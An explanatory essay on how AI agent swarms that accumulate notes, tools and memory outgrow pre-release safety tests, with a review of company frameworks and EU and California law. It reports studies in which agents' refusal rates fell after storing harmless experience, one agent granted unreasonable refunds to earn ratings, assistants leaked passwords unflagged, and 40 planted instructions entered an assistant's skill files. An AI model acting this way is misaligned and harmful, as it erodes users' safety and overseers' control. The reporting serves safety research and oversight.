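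Another team, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, reached a related result more slowly. They worked with several AI models for most of a year, and by August 22 they had a verified proof for the Euler equations with an outside force. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a blog post on the dispute that followed, Willison (2026) notes that Buckmaster had put all the project's drafts into Codex and asked whether OpenAI had trained on them. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that its own proofs differ significantly. The company considers it unlikely, but can't rule out, that data derived from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If that happened, some of the relevant knowledge could have reached the agents through their models' weights.

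A cleaner experiment would freeze the final version of the model and give several swarms 130 billion tokens each. One swarm could share everything as before, another could keep its groups isolated, and a third could start without the Euler solution. At the public GPT-6 Astra price that Willison uses, each swarm would cost about $6.5 million.

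## What it means for safety testing and regulation

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into computers. They run these tests on the finished weights, in a harness they choose. If agents later add their own tools and notes, the system in use differs from the one developers tested.

Suppose a company tests a new model on 20 simulated break-ins, giving each agent a command line, a time limit and an empty memory. Three of the 20 attempts succeed, which the company considers low enough to release the model. A customer then has 500 agents look for flaws in its own software. Within six months the agents have built a scanner, written 300 skills and recorded which attacks work on which kinds of server. An agent that starts with all of this might succeed in 8 of the 20 break-ins, although the model's weights haven't changed. It might also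 be less careful, because every break-in in its records was authorised.

Accumulation can therefore change both what agents can do and what they are willing to do. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) concludes that as memory drifts across sessions, reliability comes to depend on the whole harness rather than the model alone. Accumulation can also happen without anyone planning it, as OpenAI found when its agents set up their own message board.

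### What developers' tests allow for

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The policy covers new models, agentic systems that are substantially more capable than earlier ones, and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model. A much better harness could therefore require a new assessment, at least if OpenAI builds or runs it.

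Some tests also take extra computation into account. In its preview card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI plots scores against the amount of reasoning per problem instead of reporting a single number. But a curve for agents that start without notes doesn't show what they could do with six months of inherited notes.

How much a swarm's accumulated tools matter depends on how close its models already are to a risk threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High risk in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, so the safeguards for that level already apply. None reached High in AI self-improvement, but accumulated tools could still bring a swarm of them up to that level.

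Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, defines its thresholds in terms of "AI systems". One threshold depends partly on how people use the system, including how much access it has to sensitive assets. The triggers for extra assessment, however, are based on models. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and adds an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed. Neither trigger mentions a changed harness. A regular report could still take new tools into account, but many changes could accumulate between reports. At the pace of Carlini's compiler project, each agent slot would run about 1,600 sessions in six months.

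Another approach is to leave a safety margin, so that a model that passes is still well short of the danger level. Anthropic's first policy included a margin for a sixfold increase in scale. By October 2024, Anthropic had found that it couldn't predict such margins with confidence, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. A margin for artifacts would be even harder to set, because it depends on what other people's agents will write after the release.

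### Measured declines in caution

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the word *misevolution* for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. Several of its experiments kept the weights fixed. In one, an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and wrote down the strategies that worked. The model's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before this to 54.4% with the strategies in its context.

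*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on websites and in a simulated household. The agents collected experience only from harmless tasks and then received harmful requests. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose for every model on all three benchmarks, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points.

| Model | What it had accumulated | Harmful requests that succeeded, before | After |
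|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Strategies for fixing bugs | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | A workflow tuned for coding | 54.4% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | Procedures from harmless web tasks | 37% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Procedures from harmless web tasks | 17% | 23% |

Longer prompts alone didn't cause the rise. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the retrieved experience with extra instructions of the same length, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate on the web tasks went back to 17% and GPT-4o's to 38%. Their explanation is that an agent learns from records of completed tasks how to proceed but not when to stop. Retrieving more records made the problem worse, even though each record was harmless.

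Some of the change is better described as a gain in ability. In 18% to 39% of the household cases that turned from safe to unsafe, the retrieved record had mainly helped the agent produce its answer in the right format. The agent may have been just as willing to do the task before, but unable to complete it.

Most of the fall in the workflow's refusal rate could come from making three attempts and favoring any answer over a refusal, which is a simpler explanation than a loss of caution. The tuned workflow combines three separate attempts into one answer, and it tended to favor the most detailed. If each attempt independently refuses 36.3% of the time, as the original single attempt did, all three refuse only 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time, close to the measured rate of 5.6%. The danger is the same, but people can fix it by changing how the workflow selects from the attempts.

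When Shao and colleagues told the Qwen3 agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate recovered only partly, from 54.4% to 66.9%. Zhao and colleagues found that keeping records of past refusals made agents safer, but the agents then also refused harmless requests more often.

Safety can also decline suddenly. In a customer service simulation by Shao and colleagues, an agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. This was a single run tested on ten questions, so it doesn't show how often such collapses happen.

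The same trend appears in newer models. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding assistants whose memory held a note they had written themselves, describing a routine that exposed passwords. The researchers filled the rest of the memory with unrelated, harmless work. The more of this work there was, the more often the assistants exposed the passwords, in all seven combinations of model and platform. Claude Opus 4.6 worsened the least. GPT-5.4 reached a rate of 10% (2 of 20 tests) on one platform and 30% (6 of 20) on another, but the exact rates are uncertain with so few tests. No assistant pointed out the problem.

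### Unsafe tools that stay because they work

A system that keeps whatever raises its score can keep an unsafe tool because it works well. Lin, Deng and colleagues (a different team from AHE's) call this a *capability ratchet* in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (June 2026). They add that selection may remove safety checks, because checks take time and sometimes block a task that would otherwise succeed.

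Lin and colleagues argue that unsafe tools can outlast safe ones, but they don't measure this over generations. The closest evidence comes from Shao and colleagues, who gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first unpacks an ordinary archive and may save a tool for doing so. The second archive may contain a file that would land outside the intended folder and overwrite something important. Across all pairs, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. (Lin and colleagues cite over 76%, which was the result for the worst of the eight models.) The experiment shows that agents write and reuse unsafe tools, but it had no repeated rounds of selection, so it can't show that these tools outlast safe ones.

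Lin and colleagues also argue that harmless tools can combine into something harmful. For example, a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email can together send private files to a stranger. Their reasoning is sound, and testing becomes harder because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. The 37 checked skills in the experiment by Shang and colleagues form 666 pairs, and the 179 unchecked ones form 15,931. But there is little evidence that harmful combinations arise on their own. Lin and colleagues cite one earlier study, in which even the safest agents made potentially severe mistakes in 23.9% of tests, and they include one combination among their own attack scenarios.

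They deliberately tried to plant 40 harmful instructions in two popular open-source assistants, Hermes and OpenClaw, both running on GPT-5. Hermes reviews its own conversations and turns them into skills without asking for approval, and all 40 instructions ended up in its skill files. OpenClaw held all 40 for user approval. The experiment counted an attack as successful once the instruction was stored, whether or not it later did harm, and didn't test whether users would notice anything wrong before approving it.

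Hermes has a security scanner for skills that users install, but it doesn't check skills the agent writes. When the researchers ran the attacks through the scanner, they reported in their results that it blocked 1 of 40, but in their conclusion that it blocked 5 of 8, so it is unclear how well the scanner works.

### Why artifacts are easier to control than weights

The ratchet can be reversed, although Lin and colleagues describe it as irreversible. Artifacts are files, so their owner can read them, delete an unsafe tool or restore an older copy. Nobody can remove a single unwanted behavior from a model's weights as cleanly.

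People can also test artifacts separately from the model. *Learning on the Job* (2026) does this by comparing models with and without a frozen memory. A safety team could use the same method to find out whether a set of notes makes an agent more dangerous.

Most measured gains are small, which is another reason for calm. Many improvements shrank or disappeared on new tasks, and some came from flaws in the grading. If six months of notes raise a swarm's success rate by two percentage points, the original test is still a good guide to what the swarm can do.

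This argument applies less well to caution. The Qwen3 agent's refusal rate fell by 45 points after three rounds of bug fixing, a much larger change than most measured gains in ability. Refusal often depends on a single decision at the start, which a few lines of text can reverse. A hard task requires many correct steps, and notes may help with only some of them.

A reviewer has to run the agents to find out whether they have become less careful. By reading the files, a reviewer can spot a stolen password or an obvious attack, but the bug-fixing strategies contained no harmful requests, and the tuned workflow looked harmless too.

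Control also depends on who has the artifacts. The company that trained the model knows how to test for dangerous abilities, but its customers hold most of the artifacts. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can accumulate tools that no developer or regulator sees.

### What the law covers

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that company frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act. Like those frameworks, the laws centre their rules for the most capable AI on models. The table describes the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, its code of practice from July 2025, and California's law, SB 53, as signed in September 2025.

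| Rule | What it covers | What calls for a new assessment or report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | A continuing duty to assess the risks, with no specific trigger for a changed harness |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Complete systems with certain uses, such as screening job applicants | A substantial change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment |
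| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Models with systemic risk, including the tools they can use | Good reason to think that the earlier case for safety no longer holds |
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Release of a new or "substantially modified" model |

The tokens a swarm uses to improve its notes probably don't count toward either computation threshold, because improving notes isn't training. A model just below a threshold would therefore stay below it, however much its agents add to their notes.

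The code of practice comes closest to covering artifacts. Companies that sign it agree to update their risk report on a model if the model's safety case weakens, for example because the model has gained access to new tools or because systems use it in a materially different way. A swarm that built itself powerful new tools would seem to trigger this duty. But the duty falls on the model's provider, which may not know what a customer's agents have built.

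The EU's rules for high-risk systems, which don't apply yet, cover the deployed system, including one that keeps learning. Changes to the system don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specifies them in advance and assesses them at the start. A provider could perhaps specify how a swarm's memory may grow, though it would be hard to assess notes that don't exist yet. Many swarms, such as those that write ordinary software, would probably fall outside the list of high-risk uses anyway.

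SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they decide that a model has been modified enough to need a new report, so they have some freedom to decide whether changes to the harness count. The law also requires them to assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally and to send the state regular summaries. That requirement could cover a swarm inside the company that trained the model, but not a customer's swarm.

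The clearest gap therefore arises when a customer's agents greatly extend what a model can do in an area that isn't on the high-risk list, because none of these rules clearly requires anyone to test that system again.

### Retesting and keeping records

Al-Tawaha and colleagues offer a practical way to retest a system as it accumulates artifacts:

1. Save a copy of the memory at regular intervals.
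2. Give agents the same set of test requests with each copy, without letting them add to it.
3. Run the same requests with no memory.
4. Count the failures that occur only with memory and that someone can trace to something in it.

The comparison without memory is necessary because the work may change over time. When the researchers replayed an Enron employee's emails from the period before the company collapsed, violations rose even for an assistant with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

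Researchers simulated offices with about 4,000 interactions each and tested 40 requests after every 200 interactions. This gave 20 checkpoints and 1,600 responses for each type of memory, including the runs without it. The failure rate rose to between 30% and 50% with memory systems that searched the whole history, but stayed at about 10% to 20% with a short-term memory. The researchers chose requests that were likely to cause trouble, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. Still, the result suggests that letting old memories expire would be an easy precaution.

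Smaller increases in harmful responses take more test requests to detect. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, detecting a rise from 1% to 20% takes about 40 requests per version, while a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300.

Small declines in safety can add up. Lin and colleagues calculate that losing 1% of safe behaviour per generation, too little for most tests to detect, would remove about 40% of it after 50 generations (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6). They assume a constant rate of loss, whereas Zhao and colleagues mostly saw a sharp early decline followed by a plateau. Either way, testers should compare each new version with the original release as well as with the version before it.

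Tests of dangerous abilities require much more time and work, since an agent may spend hours on one attempt and an expert may have to judge the result. Testing more often can also lower the quality of each test. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. A developer could run short tests on every saved copy and reserve the longer ones for copies whose results have changed. OpenAI's framework already distinguishes between automated tests and less frequent "deep dives", though it applies them to models.

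Lin and colleagues also propose recording every change the agents make, how the system tested it and what it passed on. If a swarm began to behave badly, investigators could trace the problem to a particular skill and find everything derived from it. But detailed records contain private information. In one example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, an assistant at a medical practice uses one patient's treatment history in a reply to another. A complete audit trail would keep that history even after someone had deleted it from the working memory.

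Lin and colleagues also propose putting the most important safety rules where agents can't edit them, as AHE does with its grader. This takes little effort, but it protects only the rules people thought of in advance.

Human approval, as in OpenClaw, takes reviewers' time. In the experiment by Shang and colleagues, the unchecked library grew by about 36 skills per round of 50 tasks. A person who spent ten minutes reviewing each skill would need about six hours per round, and a swarm of 500 agents could produce far more skills.

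Automatic monitors can reduce the work. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built one that checks what an agent has retrieved and predicts failures before the agent answers. It caught 97% to 98% of the failures in the two simulated offices, but its scores imply that roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. A false alarm does little harm if it only makes the agent answer without its memory, but if it sends the case to a person, it takes up that person's attention.
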